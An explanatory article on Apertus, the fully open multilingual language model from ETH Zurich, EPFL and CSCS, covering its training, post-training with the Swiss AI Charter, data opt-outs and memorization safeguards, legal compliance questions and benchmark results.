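# Apertus, the Open Multilingual Language Model from ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS

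## What Apertus is and how it was trained

Apertus, Latin for "open", is a family of large language models. Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL in Lausanne, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) under a joint programme called the Swiss AI Initiative. They released the first models on 2 September 2025, and the telecommunications company Swisscom, the programme's strategic partner, announced them the same day (Swisscom, 2025). Martin Jaggi and Antoine Bosselut of EPFL and Imanol Schlag of ETH Zurich lead the project. The models carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows both research and commercial use (CSCS, 2026).

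A language model reads text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its predictions depend on its parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Apertus comes in two main sizes, with 8 billion (8B) and 70 billion (70B) parameters. Training starts with pretraining, by far the longer of its two phases, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and to prefer some kinds of answers over others.

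### Degrees of openness

In *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, Ibrahim (2026) sorts models into three groups by how much their developers publish. The developer of a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, publishes no weights, code or data, and people can use the model only through the company's service. An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen, has weights that anyone can download and adapt, but its developer does not necessarily publish the training code or data. The developer of a fully open model publishes the weights, the training code and the means to rebuild the training data. Apertus is fully open, as is OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI in the United States.

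Outsiders can run and modify an open-weight model but cannot check what went into it. In *Apertus 1.5*, the technical report on the current version, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) say that a fully open project should publish its weights, data, code, recipes and values (the written principles that guide the model's answers). The team lists every dataset in the version it used and publishes the processing scripts, but anyone repeating the training must get third-party data from the original providers. To download version 1.5, users must accept a usage policy and share a username and email address, according to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, the model's documentation page.

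### Releases

The September 2025 release contained the 8B and 70B models, each in a base version straight from pretraining and an "Instruct" version for conversation. On 15 June 2026 the team added Apertus Mini. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Fully Open Foundation Model for Sovereign AI* describes it as 16 small models that demonstrate distillation (training a small model to imitate a larger one) and quantization (storing each weight with fewer bits).

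Apertus 1.5 followed on 24 July 2026, again at 8B and 70B. The team continued pretraining the older models, using about 4 trillion more tokens for the 8B and 2 trillion for the 70B. The new models accept images and audio as well as text. Speech processing is experimental, according to *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) from Public AI, the project's official international host. The models have an optional thinking mode, in which they write out their reasoning before answering, and can take in 262,144 tokens at once, four times as many as before.

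The official roadmap foresees Apertus 2.0 in 2027, as Ibrahim reports. Public AI promised it in July 2026 "in months, not years".

### Pretraining

*Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) documents how the first version was trained. Apertus is a dense decoder-only transformer, the standard design. Text passes through a stack of similar layers, 32 in the 8B model and 80 in the 70B. In each layer, an attention step gives each token information from the tokens before it, and a feed-forward step then processes each token separately. "Dense" means that every prediction uses all the parameters. Many other recent models send each token through only a few of many specialised blocks. The team investigated that design but did not consider it safe enough for the first run.

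A multilingual model depends heavily on its tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. A tokenizer built around English splits other languages into more pieces, so the same sentence takes more computation to process. The team compared the tokenizers of four model families on 55 languages and adapted the one from Mistral-Nemo, a model from the French company Mistral. It had the lowest Gini coefficient of the four, meaning that the number of tokens needed for the same text was the most even across languages. The tokenizer of Google's Gemma-2 was about as efficient but used a vocabulary twice as large as Mistral-Nemo's 131,072 entries.

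Both models then trained on 15 trillion tokens of openly available text, which the team had filtered for website opt-outs, personal data and toxic content. The data changed in five stages:

| Stage | Tokens seen by the 70B | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 5 trillion | Broad educational web text in English, web text in other languages, some code and mathematics |
| 2 | 5 to 9 trillion | Stricter selection of the English text |
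| 3 | 9 to 12 trillion | Much more mathematics |
| 4 | 12 to 13.5 trillion | A better English collection (DCLM-Edu); in 20 large languages, the best 10% of documents instead of the best 33% |
| 5 | 13.5 to 15 trillion | Better-rated code, Wikipedia, translated texts and examples of instructions |

The 8B model skipped the second stage and stayed on the first mixture up to 7 trillion tokens. Based on the sizes of the available datasets, code and mathematics grew from about 3% of the data in the first stage to about 11% in the last. Non-English text makes up about 40% of the data overall, but its share fell to roughly a third in the final two stages.

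To choose the mixtures, the team took a partly trained model with 1.5 billion parameters and finished its training on 100 billion tokens, replacing 30% of the usual data with a candidate dataset. DCLM-Edu helped most, raising the average benchmark score from 44.7% to 45.4%.

EPFL gives the number of languages in the training data as "more than 1,000" in its launch announcement, *Apertus*, while Hernández-Cano and colleagues give 1,811. The exact figure is the number of languages in FineWeb-2, the public web collection that supplied most of the non-English text, and the team kept all of them. Both figures describe the same data. The round one looks like a cautious minimum for the general public, although EPFL gives no reason for it. Neither figure shows how much text each language contributed.

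The team trained Apertus on Alps, the CSCS supercomputer, using up to 4,096 specialised chips called GPUs. Training the 70B model on 4,096 GPUs took three months, according to slides by Schlag (2026). Throughout training, the team used the Goldfish loss, a variant of the usual training objective that skips about 2% of the tokens so that the model cannot easily memorise passages. A last phase on longer documents extended the context, the amount of text the model can handle at once, from 4,096 to 65,536 tokens.

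### Tests of the recipe

Two ingredients were new at this scale. One is the activation function, the simple non-linear formula inside each feed-forward step. Apertus uses xIELU:

xIELU(x) = aₚx² + 0.5x for x > 0, and aₙ(eˣ − 1) − aₙx + 0.5x for x ≤ 0

Here aₚ and aₙ are numbers learned separately for each layer. The other component is the optimizer, the rule for updating the weights based on the errors in each training step. The usual choice, AdamW, follows a running average of recent corrections. AdEMAMix adds a second average that reaches much further back, which is meant to help in long training runs.

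Hernández-Cano and colleagues first tested each change separately on a 1.5B model trained on 100 billion tokens, comparing the training loss, a measure of prediction error. The baseline, a well-tuned Llama-type model, reached 2.037. AdEMAMix lowered that to 2.002 and xIELU to 1.997, while the other changes made little difference to the loss. The team then combined the successful changes with the Goldfish loss in a 3B model, which reached the baseline's final loss with 30 to 40% fewer tokens.

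The replay of OLMo2, the Allen Institute's model, is more informative than the comparison with the team's own baseline, which may simply have been weak. The team used the Apertus recipe to train models of matching size on the same data, in the same order, as OLMo2's first 20,000 training steps. At 1B the Apertus version needed 46% fewer tokens to reach the same loss, and at 7B it needed 30% fewer. If anything, the comparison put Apertus at a disadvantage, because its larger vocabulary makes each prediction harder. But the replay covered only the first 40 billion tokens at 1B and 80 billion at 7B, and the saving was smaller for the larger model. Neither test establishes how much the recipe saved at 70B over 15 trillion tokens.

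Some evidence suggests that the 70B run was not well tuned. Models usually improve visibly when the learning rate, the size of each adjustment, is lowered at the end of training. The 8B model did, but the 70B hardly improved. The team's main hypothesis was that the 70B's learning rate had been too low from the start, and the tight schedule had left no time to test others. Xu and colleagues later found that doubling it worked better. So the savings in the small tests may well be real, but the 70B may still have learned less from its 15 trillion tokens than it could have.

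Late in training, the team tried to speed up the run by switching from 16-bit numbers to FP8, an 8-bit format. Throughput rose by about 26%, but after around 300 billion tokens the loss jumped, so the team rolled the model back and continued in 16 bits.

### Post-training

Post-training began with supervised finetuning, in which the model learns from examples of requests with good answers. The team's itemised count of the final collection comes to 4,184,087 examples, but they give the total as about 3.8 million in the accompanying text. More than half of the examples are multilingual or regional. They cover 149 languages, far fewer than the pretraining data. About 46,000 are in Romansh, Switzerland's fourth national language, which has about 60,000 speakers. The Romansh examples include dictionary entries, translated sentences and exercises in telling the language's six written varieties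 apart.

The next step was preference training, which makes better answers more likely and worse ones less likely. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. Apertus 1.0 used a newer method, Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO), which gives each answer its own reward. For every prompt, the finetuned model generates ten answers, and a separate scoring model grades them. A candidate answer's reward is the share of those ten answers whose grades it equals or beats.

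Suppose the ten answers score −1.2, −0.4, 0.1, 0.3, 0.8, 1.1, 1.5, 1.9, 2.4 and 3.0. A candidate with a score of 1.6 equals or beats seven of them, so its reward is 0.7. A candidate with 3.5 beats them all and gets 1.0, and a candidate with −0.9 beats only the lowest and gets 0.1. Ranks avoid the problem that a raw score of 2 may be excellent for one prompt and mediocre for another.

Training then moves the model towards a target probability for each answer. For a reward r, the target is the old probability multiplied by exp(r/β)/Z, where Z = β(exp(1/β) − 1) and β sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. With β = 1, for example, Z is 1.72, so the candidate with reward 1.0 should become 1.58 times as likely as before, the one with 0.7 should become 1.17 times as likely, and the one with 0.1 only 0.64 times. The team divided β by the length of the answer, which gave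 an average value of about 0.03. At that value, only answers with a reward above roughly 0.89 gain probability. For each prompt, the team trained on one answer that beat all ten and one from around the bottom fifth. In the team's comparisons, QRPO and DPO did about equally well at 8B, and QRPO did better at 70B.

### The Swiss AI Charter

An existing scoring model graded the answers to 380,537 ordinary prompts, such as technical or factual questions. Such models reflect general ideas of a helpful answer, and the team did not want to rely on them where people's values differ. It therefore wrote the Swiss AI Charter, eleven articles that draw on Swiss constitutional traditions such as neutrality, consensus-building and multilingualism. Some articles cover basic quality, such as the use of verified facts, while others cover privacy, group decisions or the resolution of value conflicts. Article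 10 requires that humans keep ultimate control and that the AI show no "self-preservation or power-seeking".

The team used the Charter to train Apertus on 72,698 contested prompts. Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, served as the judge. It received the full Charter, a question and an answer, and rated the answer from 1 to 9. The team weighted each possible rating by the probability the judge gave it, so 60% for an 8 and 40% for a 7 yields a score of 7.6. The judge also compared the five best answers to each prompt in pairs. The team then used the results as rewards in QRPO.

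Much therefore depends on Qwen3-32B's interpretation of a Swiss document. The model also classified which prompts were contested and generated some of the candidate answers. The team checked the classification against 800 labels from volunteers at the two universities and found 73% accuracy, on a task where two volunteers agreed with each other only 66% of the time. The check on the ratings was weaker. The team used Qwen3-32B to make good answers progressively worse, then tested whether the same model, as judge, could put them back in order. This tests the judge's consistency, but not whether Swiss readers would rate answers on topics such as neutrality or asylum the same way.

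The Charter itself did go before the public, in a survey of 163 Swiss residents. Respondents read each article and stated how far chatbots should follow it, from "always" to "always not". Average agreement was 97.3%, and the lowest figure was 92.6%, for the article on not giving licensed professional advice. These percentages leave out neutral answers; with those counted, about 91% of answers were favourable. (The eleven published rates in fact average 96.4%, a discrepancy that changes nothing of substance.)

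Hernández-Cano and colleagues conclude that the Charter "captures shared Swiss values", but their survey supports a narrower claim. Respondents judged the principles one at a time, and few people will object to accuracy, courtesy or the prevention of harm when they don't have to give up anything for them. Contested questions are hard because such principles conflict, for instance when respecting a person's autonomy conflicts with protecting that person from harm, and the main survey question posed no such conflict. A second task asked people to rank the articles by importance. They ranked knowledge and reasoning clearly highest, with harm prevention and human control also high, but a general ranking does not settle how an answer should balance two principles in a given case. The team also did not survey another country, so the results cannot show that the values are distinctively Swiss.

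### How version 1.5 differs

Apertus 1.5 keeps the architecture and treats pictures and sound as additional tokens. An image tokenizer turns each block of 16 × 16 pixels into one of 131,072 codes, so a picture of 512 × 512 pixels takes 1,024 tokens. A minute of audio takes 2,400 tokens. The models were trained to predict these new tokens only in the first stage of the continued training. After that they were trained to predict only text, and the released versions cannot produce images or sound.

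The work went less smoothly than the first run. Xu and colleagues report that they discarded their first attempt at the 8B model. Its learning rate was too high, and the launch scripts had left out the high-quality English text, mathematics and code without warning, because the data was scattered across personal directories. The team trained the 70B model on only half the intended tokens to free the machines for the next generation of Apertus.

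Post-training changed more. The team added reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, and replaced QRPO with DPO. They also added a short final stage for the Charter, now called the Apertus Charter. In this stage, the model answers a prompt, a newer Qwen model writes feedback on the answer based on the Charter, and training shifts the model's probabilities towards those it would assign with that feedback in its context. Only the released 8B went through this stage. It damaged the 70B's mathematics, so the team dropped it for that model and, after the release, traced the damage to a mismatch in the tokenizer settings. A corrected run raised the 70B's Charter score by only 2.4%. DPO had already raised that score by 21.3 points, even though its judge graded general qualities such as helpfulness without using the Charter. The score seems to reflect general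 answer quality at least as much as anything specific to the Charter.

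## Website opt-outs, memorization and the claims of legal compliance

Website owners use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers, the programs that collect web pages automatically, which pages not to fetch. A crawler that honours the file follows the rules in place when it visits. But large text collections combine pages gathered over many years, and owners began to block AI crawlers in large numbers only in mid-2023. A newspaper that blocked them in 2024 may therefore still have its articles from 2015 in the collections. To address this, the Apertus team applied each website's current rules to copies of its pages from earlier years, a method called retroactive opt-out.

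### Applying current rules to old copies

Hernández-Cano and colleagues describe a procedure with four steps:

1. Rank web domains by how much text they supply to FineWeb (English) and FineWeb-2 (other languages).
2. Take the top million English domains and the top million non-English ones.
3. Read each domain's robots.txt as of January 2025 and look for blocks on 11 AI crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot, or on all crawlers at once.
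4. Delete the text of blocked sites from every crawl between 2013 and 2024.

The filter removed any site that blocked at least one of these crawlers. This shrank the English collection FineWeb-Edu from 4.9 to 4.5 trillion tokens (about 8%) and FineWeb-2 from 47 to 45 trillion (about 4%). By the team's count, sites that blocked GPTBot supplied 82% of the removed English documents.

The team treated the lack of an opt-out as consent, so it kept text from sites that had no robots.txt or had gone offline by January 2025. It did not check domains below the top million in each group. A block added in February 2025 was too late, and no later block can change a model that has finished training.

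Copies on other sites are a bigger gap, because a robots.txt file covers only the website it is on. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025), Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues searched FineWeb-Edu for documents that share a run of 50 tokens with a New York Times article. The newspaper blocks AI crawlers, but the opt-out filter lowered the share of matching documents only from 0.354% to 0.267%. Many of the remaining matches came from sites that had republished the articles.

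### What the opt-outs cost in performance

Fan and colleagues, who include all three leaders of the Apertus project, also trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, one from the full English collection and the other from the filtered version. On ten general benchmarks, the full-data model averaged 42.5% and the filtered model 42.8%. The filtered model's lead comes entirely from one benchmark, Winogrande. Without it, the filtered model averages 41.1% and the full-data model 41.4%. Both gaps are small enough to be noise. When the team also removed 1,158 news publishers, about 4% of the tokens, the average was still 42.6%.

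Medicine was an exception. The researchers took a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens of filtered data and trained it on 100 billion more, with or without text from blocked medical sites. On questions about biomedical research, it scored 63.0% with that text and 61.4% without it. On a set of health and science claims, it scored 46.9% and 44.5%. A much shorter run had shown no gain on the biomedical questions, so excluding these sites may hurt performance more as training gets longer.

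The opt-outs therefore probably reduced Apertus's general knowledge only slightly. But the main comparison trained both models on the same number of tokens, so it measured the effect of changing the mix of text, not of having less text available. Fan and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for larger models, and Apertus 70B has almost 50 times as many parameters as theirs.

### Personal data, toxic text and licences

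The personal-data filter finds email addresses, IP addresses and IBANs (international bank account numbers) by their fixed patterns and replaces them with neutral markers. It does not look for names, home addresses, phone numbers or medical details. The team also left mathematics and code unfiltered, because too many harmless strings there look like identifiers.

The team trained a separate toxicity classifier for each of nine languages, including English, Chinese, German, French and Italian, and deleted the 5% of documents with the highest scores in each language. The filter therefore removes the same share whether a language's web pages contain a lot of abuse or very little. The team did not filter FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Edu, because it judged that selecting them for educational value had already cleaned them. These two collections supplied the English web text in the first stage of pretraining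 and in the last two, so most of the English web text never went through the toxicity filter.

The team was stricter about licences in post-training than in pretraining. For pretraining, it chose code with permissive licences but did not require a licence for ordinary web pages. Hernández-Cano and colleagues use "permissive content" to describe web text from sites that had not opted out, much of which is presumably under copyright. For post-training, the team accepted only datasets whose licences allow redistribution and commercial use. It excluded those with unclear terms or with "share-alike" conditions, which require derived works to carry the same licence.

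The Apertus team tested the effect of the licence filter by finetuning a partly trained 8B model on Tulu 3, a collection of instruction examples, with and without it. With the filter, the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 0.513 to 0.253 under strict marking. The average over 13 English benchmarks fell from 0.466 to 0.435. The technical report gives this average as 0.443 and 0.417, but those are the scores on a single benchmark, BBQ, which tests for social bias.

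The drop in the corrected means comes from two of the 13 columns, both versions of MMLU, rather than from a general decline. The mean of the other 11 was 0.455 before filtering and 0.456 after. MMLU fell less under the more lenient marking, from 0.538 to 0.391, so part of the drop may be due to answers in a form that the strict marking rejected, but a substantial loss remains. The mean of six multilingual measures fell slightly, from 0.474 to 0.456.

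### How the Goldfish loss works

The filters decide what the model reads. The Goldfish loss, which *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!* (2024) introduced, limits what it can learn to recite by leaving some tokens out of the usual measure of prediction error:

L = −(1/|G|) × Σ Gᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

P is the probability the model gives the correct token xᵢ based on the tokens before it. Gᵢ is 1 if the token counts toward the loss and 0 if it doesn't, and |G| is the number of tokens that count. Suppose the model gives four successive correct tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.9, and the loss excludes the third. The loss is then (0.693 + 1.386 + 0.105)/3 = 0.73, and the model gets no training signal for predicting the third token.

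A hash, a fixed calculation that turns a piece of text into a number, picks the tokens to skip. Apertus's version multiplies the ID numbers of the preceding 50 tokens and uses the result to look up an entry in a table of random numbers between 0 and 1. If the entry is below 0.02, training skips the next token. Since the same 50 tokens always lead to the same entry, training skips the same tokens in every exact copy of a passage. If the choice were random each time, the model would learn from the second copy what training had skipped in the first.

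A passage of 500 tokens has about ten such gaps. If the model has memorized all the other tokens and predicts each missing one correctly with a probability of 0.5, its chance of reproducing the whole passage is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. If the wording is predictable enough to raise that probability to 0.9 per gap, the chance rises to 35%. The method therefore protects distinctive prose better than formulaic text. It targets only wording, so a model can still learn a fact about a person from many differently worded pages.

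### The memorization experiment

To test the method, the team planted passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books, in the training data between 1 and 128 times. It then gave the models the opening of each passage and compared the next 500 tokens they generated with the original. The main measure, Rouge-L, is the share of the original's tokens that also appear in the model's text in the same order, with gaps allowed. Unrelated book passages score about 0.18 because they share common words.

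Apertus stayed at that level, with the 70B model scoring 0.178 on passages it had never seen and 0.188 on those it had seen 128 times. These scores could have been misleading, because the model often fell into repetitive loops when it always chose the most likely token, and looping text has little in common with the original passage. The team repeated the test with some randomness in choosing tokens. The loops went away and the scores hardly changed (0.175 and 0.180). Because randomness also makes exact recitation harder, the two tests together are stronger evidence than either alone.

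Of 10,672 probes, 22 reached a Rouge-L of 0.7 or more. All came from famous texts that exist on the web in many versions, such as the Bible, Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems and the US Constitution. The hash fails on these texts because a single differing token changes its output, so training skips different tokens for the next 50 places. The planted passages had a line break about every 21.5 tokens, so a web copy with other line breaks almost never has the same 50 tokens in a row. With two such versions, only about one token in 2,500 (2% of 2%) is skipped in both, and the model can learn nearly all the text from one copy or the other.

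*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) argues that near-duplicates should count as training data for this reason. By that standard, the model saw famous passages more often than the team planted them. A newspaper article that many sites have republished can also get past the website opt-out filter, and small differences between the copies can then make the Goldfish loss ineffective. The Gutenberg test provides little evidence about such articles because most of its passages had few other copies online.

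It is hard to say how much of the good result is due to the Goldfish loss, because no Apertus 8B or 70B was trained without it. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025), which also settled on the 2% rate and the 50-token window, makes the direct comparison using Llama-type models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, trained on 83 billion tokens. After 128 exposures, the ordinary 8B model scored above 0.95 on most passages, while models with the Goldfish loss stayed below 0.4. The models with the Goldfish loss did not become worse at other tasks, and the 8B version slightly outperformed the ordinary 8B model on most benchmarks.

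That is strong evidence that the method works. But the Goldfish version of the small 8B model still recited somewhat more after many exposures, and Apertus did not. The first set of passages for Apertus was spread over about 9 trillion tokens, with roughly a hundred times as much other text between repeats, which probably helped too. A failed attempt to extract a text also does not prove that the model has not memorised it, as *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) points out.

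### Swiss law

For Swiss law, Hernández-Cano and colleagues refer to an analysis by David Rosenthal and Livio Veraldi of the law firm Vischer. *Das Training von KI-Sprachmodellen mit fremden Inhalten und Daten aus rechtlicher Sicht* (2025) covers copyright, data protection, unfair competition and contracts. Rosenthal and Veraldi summarise their conclusions in English in Vischer's *AI training* (2025). The Apertus technical report lists both as advisers, and they wrote the analysis in connection with a project at ETH's AI Center, so it is not an outside audit.

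On copyright, they first argue that training does not use a work in the legal sense, because copyright covers uses that let people enjoy a work, and nobody can read a novel in a model's weights. If a court disagreed, they would rely on the Swiss exception for scientific research, which includes commercial research and gives owners no right to opt out. They also see implied consent when someone publishes a text online without protective measures, but consider this the weakest basis, since owners can take such measures.

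If they are right, Swiss copyright law did not require the Apertus team to respect robots.txt, and the team did so voluntarily. The research exception does not cover computer programs, but the team largely avoided that problem by choosing permissively licensed code.

The first argument is least convincing for memorised text. Given the right opening words, Apertus can recite passages of Shakespeare, and a model that did this with a living author's work would let people enjoy it. Rosenthal and Veraldi answer that the model recreates the work in response to a prompt and that the weights themselves do not contain it. Critics of opt-out systems object that copyright normally requires permission in advance, so an owner who has said nothing has not agreed to anything. The reply under Swiss law is that the statutory research exception makes permission unnecessary, so the dispute depends on how broad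 that exception is.

On data protection, VISCHER argues that training in effect anonymises most personal details by turning them into general knowledge. It also argues that models mainly memorise facts about public figures, because only those facts recur often enough, and that the public has an interest in these facts. This helps explain how the project could defend such a narrow personal-data filter. But the argument covers only what usually happens, and the Gutenberg experiment did not test whether Apertus can reveal facts about private individuals.

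### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, also applies to foreign developers who place models on the EU market. Since 2 August 2025, a month before the first Apertus release, Article 53 has required providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source models that pose no "systemic risk" are exempt from the first two duties, but not from the copyright policy or the public summary.

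The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of this number is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For Apertus 70B, this gives 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴. The team's more detailed count is 6.74 × 10²⁴, about two thirds of the threshold. The 2 trillion extra tokens for version 1.5 add about 0.8 × 10²⁴, so that version also stays below the threshold. However, its usage policy could raise doubts about whether it still counts as open source under the Act.

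The project's published dataset lists and code contain much of the material needed for a training summary. For version 1.5, Xu and colleagues describe two public repositories. One lists the versions and licences of the text, image and audio sources, and the other contains the download scripts and licence filters for the images and audio.

The copyright policy is harder to judge. It must respect the opt-outs in EU copyright law, which has two exceptions for text and data mining (the automated analysis of large amounts of material). The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that one covers research organisations and cultural institutions, while the other covers everyone but lets owners opt out. Robots.txt is a common way to opt out, and the Apertus filter applies it more strictly than a crawler that checks it only once. But owners can also reserve their rights in other machine-readable ways, which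 the filter did not check.

VISCHER argues that ignoring these opt-outs could not breach the AI Act anyway, because EU copyright law does not apply to training in Switzerland. The firm concedes that EU legislators wanted to bind foreign developers, but says they failed because of careless drafting. That aim is explicit in Recital 106 of the Act, under which providers should comply wherever the training takes place. Recitals are not binding, but they guide how a law is interpreted, so VISCHER's argument is open to challenge and relying on it would be risky for a developer. Apertus depends on the argument much less than a model trained without honoring any opt-outs would.

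It is also unsettled whether the exceptions cover training generative models at all. Bonadio (2026), in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, argues that training itself does not reproduce works, because it records statistical patterns, and that the general exception would permit any temporary copies. Opponents reply that models also take in the wording of works, which goes beyond mining them for information. If the opponents are right, developers need permission even when they respect opt-outs. Freshfields' *AI Training & Copyright Part 1* (2026) counts dozens of pending infringement cases worldwide, with German courts among those examining the exception. Apertus's low memorization scores would help it if courts adopt Bonadio's view, but would not replace a licence if courts require one.

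In mid-2026 the Swiss AI Initiative's website advertised Apertus under the heading "Compliant at Scale". The text beneath described the model as "Built to meet EU AI Act requirements" and said it "respects opt-outs, removes PII, prevents memorization" (PII is personally identifiable information). By October, the Swiss AI Initiative's *Open weights, open data, open science* had the heading "Responsible at Scale" and referred to "a range of innovative techniques" for the same three purposes, without mentioning the AI Act. The later wording fits the evidence better. The team has documented its techniques, but the personal-data filter removes only three kinds of identifier, and the models can still reproduce some famous texts.

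## How well Apertus performs

The 8B version of Apertus 1.5 is one of the strongest fully open models of its size. The 70B version is weaker for its size, and the best open-weight models are well ahead of both. EPFL and its partners call Apertus "Competitive with top open models at an equivalent scale" on the project's website, but whether that is true depends on whether "open" includes models that are only open-weight.

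### Version 1.5 and its rivals

The Swiss AI Initiative released version 1.5 in July 2026 with a list of benchmarks but no scores. Xu and colleagues published the scores in October. They tested the rival models themselves, with thinking mode off throughout. Six of their 19 main benchmarks, in percent:

| Benchmark | What it asks | Apertus 1.5 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen3.5 9B | Apertus 1.5 70B | OLMo 3.1 32B | Gemma 4 31B |
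|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects | 70.5 | 67.1 | 83.7 | 76.5 | 80.1 | 90.5 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 41.2 | 59.4 | 71.4 | 52.9 | 65.3 | 78.7 |
| HumanEval | Writing short Python functions | 68.8 | 81.6 | 88.3 | 70.3 | 86.9 | 92.0 |
| IFEval | Obeying checkable instructions, such as a word limit | 87.1 | 82.8 | 84.3 | 87.8 | 86.7 | 90.9 |
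| Global-MMLU | MMLU in many languages | 59.4 | 46.4 | 74.6 | 66.5 | 65.0 | 84.7 |
| SwitzerlandQA | Regional knowledge about Switzerland, in five languages | 64.6 | 53.4 | 67.9 | 69.8 | 61.4 | 77.8 |

OLMo is the only fully open model among these rivals. The 8B Apertus does best at following instructions, where it beats every model of its class in the comparison. It also leads the fully open models on three of the five knowledge tests. OLMo 3 is far ahead of it in mathematics and code.

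The 70B compares less well with other models. OLMo 3.1, with less than half as many parameters, scores higher on 12 of the 19 benchmarks and ties on one. Gemma 4 31B scores higher on 17, and so does Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model that Meta released 19 months before Apertus 1.5.

Some rival models would probably score higher in a different test setup. K2-V2, another fully open 70B model, scored 88.1% on MMLU but only 54.4% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Every other large model in the comparison scored higher on ARC-Challenge than on MMLU. K2-V2 may have given answers in a form that the scoring software did not recognise.

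Thinking mode raises the 8B Apertus's score on the MATH benchmark from 41.2% to 57.3%, but the thinking version of OLMo 3 7B gets 74.0%. The gap is wider on the 2025 problems of AIME, a difficult American school competition, where OLMo gets 69.1%, the 8B Apertus 23.8% and the 70B Apertus 21.7%.

Apertus's long context is also less useful than its 262,144-token limit suggests. RULER tests whether a model can find and combine facts scattered through a long text. The 8B model's score falls from 87.4% at about 8,000 tokens to 50.5% at about 256,000. Qwen3.5 9B scores 93.6% at the longer length.

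Results for images and sound are mixed. The 8B is the best of the fully open models at reading documents, scoring 84.8% on the DocVQA benchmark, but the open-weight Qwen3-VL-8B scores 95.7%. On German speech, the 8B's word error rate is 16.2%, about twice that of Qwen2.5-Omni. It transcribes long English talks more accurately than its rivals, but its error rate of 36.0% is still too high for a usable transcript. The 70B scores little better than the 8B on most image tests. Xu and colleagues attribute this to its shortened training run and the low learning rate of the original model.

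### The starting point in September 2025

Hernández-Cano and colleagues compared the first 70B Instruct model with the leading open models of 2025:

| Benchmark (September 2025, in percent) | Apertus 70B | OLMo 2 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 69.6 | 77.9 | 87.5 |
| MATH | 30.8 | 44.3 | 60.3 |
| Average of five tests of cultural and regional knowledge | 61.5 | 58.1 | 69.6 |

Apertus's relative results were much the same then as they are now. It was behind in English knowledge, further behind in mathematics, and ahead of a strong fully open model on culture. Its best result came before post-training, when the base 70B model scored highest of all the models tested on XCOPA, a multilingual test of common-sense reasoning.

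The team gave two main explanations for the weak results. Unlike most of the rival models, Apertus had not gone through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which is known to improve performance in mathematics and code. The 70B's learning rate was also probably too low, which would help explain why it was so little better than the 8B.

Version 1.5 lets us check the first explanation, because Xu and colleagues recorded scores after each stage of post-training. In their setup, which differs slightly from that of 2025, the 70B of version 1.0 gets 27.8% on MATH. The 70B of version 1.5 scored 38.0% after continued pretraining and supervised finetuning, 45.8% after reinforcement learning and 52.8% after preference training. Reinforcement learning therefore accounted for about 8 of the 25 points gained, and for fewer than 5 of the 22 points the 8B gained.

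The lack of reinforcement learning seems to have been the smaller part of the problem, although the effects of the stages can't be separated exactly because each builds on the one before. Continued pretraining alone raised the base 70B model's score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, from 54.0% to 70.7%, so the first version had probably learned too little mathematics before post-training began.

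### What the language count means in use

Apertus was pretrained on 1,811 languages and post-trained on 149. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report benchmarks covering 94, about 5% of the pretraining total. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not evaluated quality in the long tail of pretraining languages, and that the data for instruction following and reasoning comes mostly from a few dozen languages. The 1,811 figure therefore counts languages in the training data, and for most of them nobody has published evidence that the model can hold a conversation or answer a question.

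Apertus clearly outperforms models trained mainly on English where tests exist. The 8B model leads OLMo 3 by 3 points on the English version of MMLU and by 13 on the multilingual version.

Apertus compares less favourably with the best open-weight models than its team suggests. Xu and colleagues write that a 13-point gap to Qwen3.5 9B on English knowledge tests "shrinks to two or three points" on multilingual and cultural ones. The 13 points are the gap on MMLU alone, while two or three points is roughly the median gap across 12 quite different multilingual tests, where the mean gap is 5.9 points. The closest like-for-like comparison is between MMLU and Global-MMLU, where the gap grows from 13 points to 15. Qwen also does better than Apertus on questions about Switzerland, and Gemma 4 and Llama 3.3 do better than the 70B version of Apertus.

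Romansh is the exception. For version 1.5, the team added 30,000 examples of translation from German into Romansh to the training data, 5,000 for each of the six written varieties. It measured the effect with ChrF, which scores from 0 to 100 how closely short strings of letters in a translation match those in a reference text. The 8B model's average score over the six varieties rose from 48.1 to 59.8, while the much larger Gemma 4 31B scored 42.5.

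Bilingual annotators confirmed the improvement by rating translations from German into Sursilvan, a variety of Romansh, without knowing which model had produced them. Their average rating rose from 51.8% for version 1.0 to 77.1% for version 1.5. EuroLLM 22B, a European fully open model, got 3.5%. The annotators were authors or their professional contacts, and they did not rate Gemma, the strongest rival in the automatic test. Apertus 1.5 still does poorly in Swiss German, scoring 34.2% for Bernese German and 28.3% for the St. Gallen dialect under the same procedure, although EuroLLM did worse on both.

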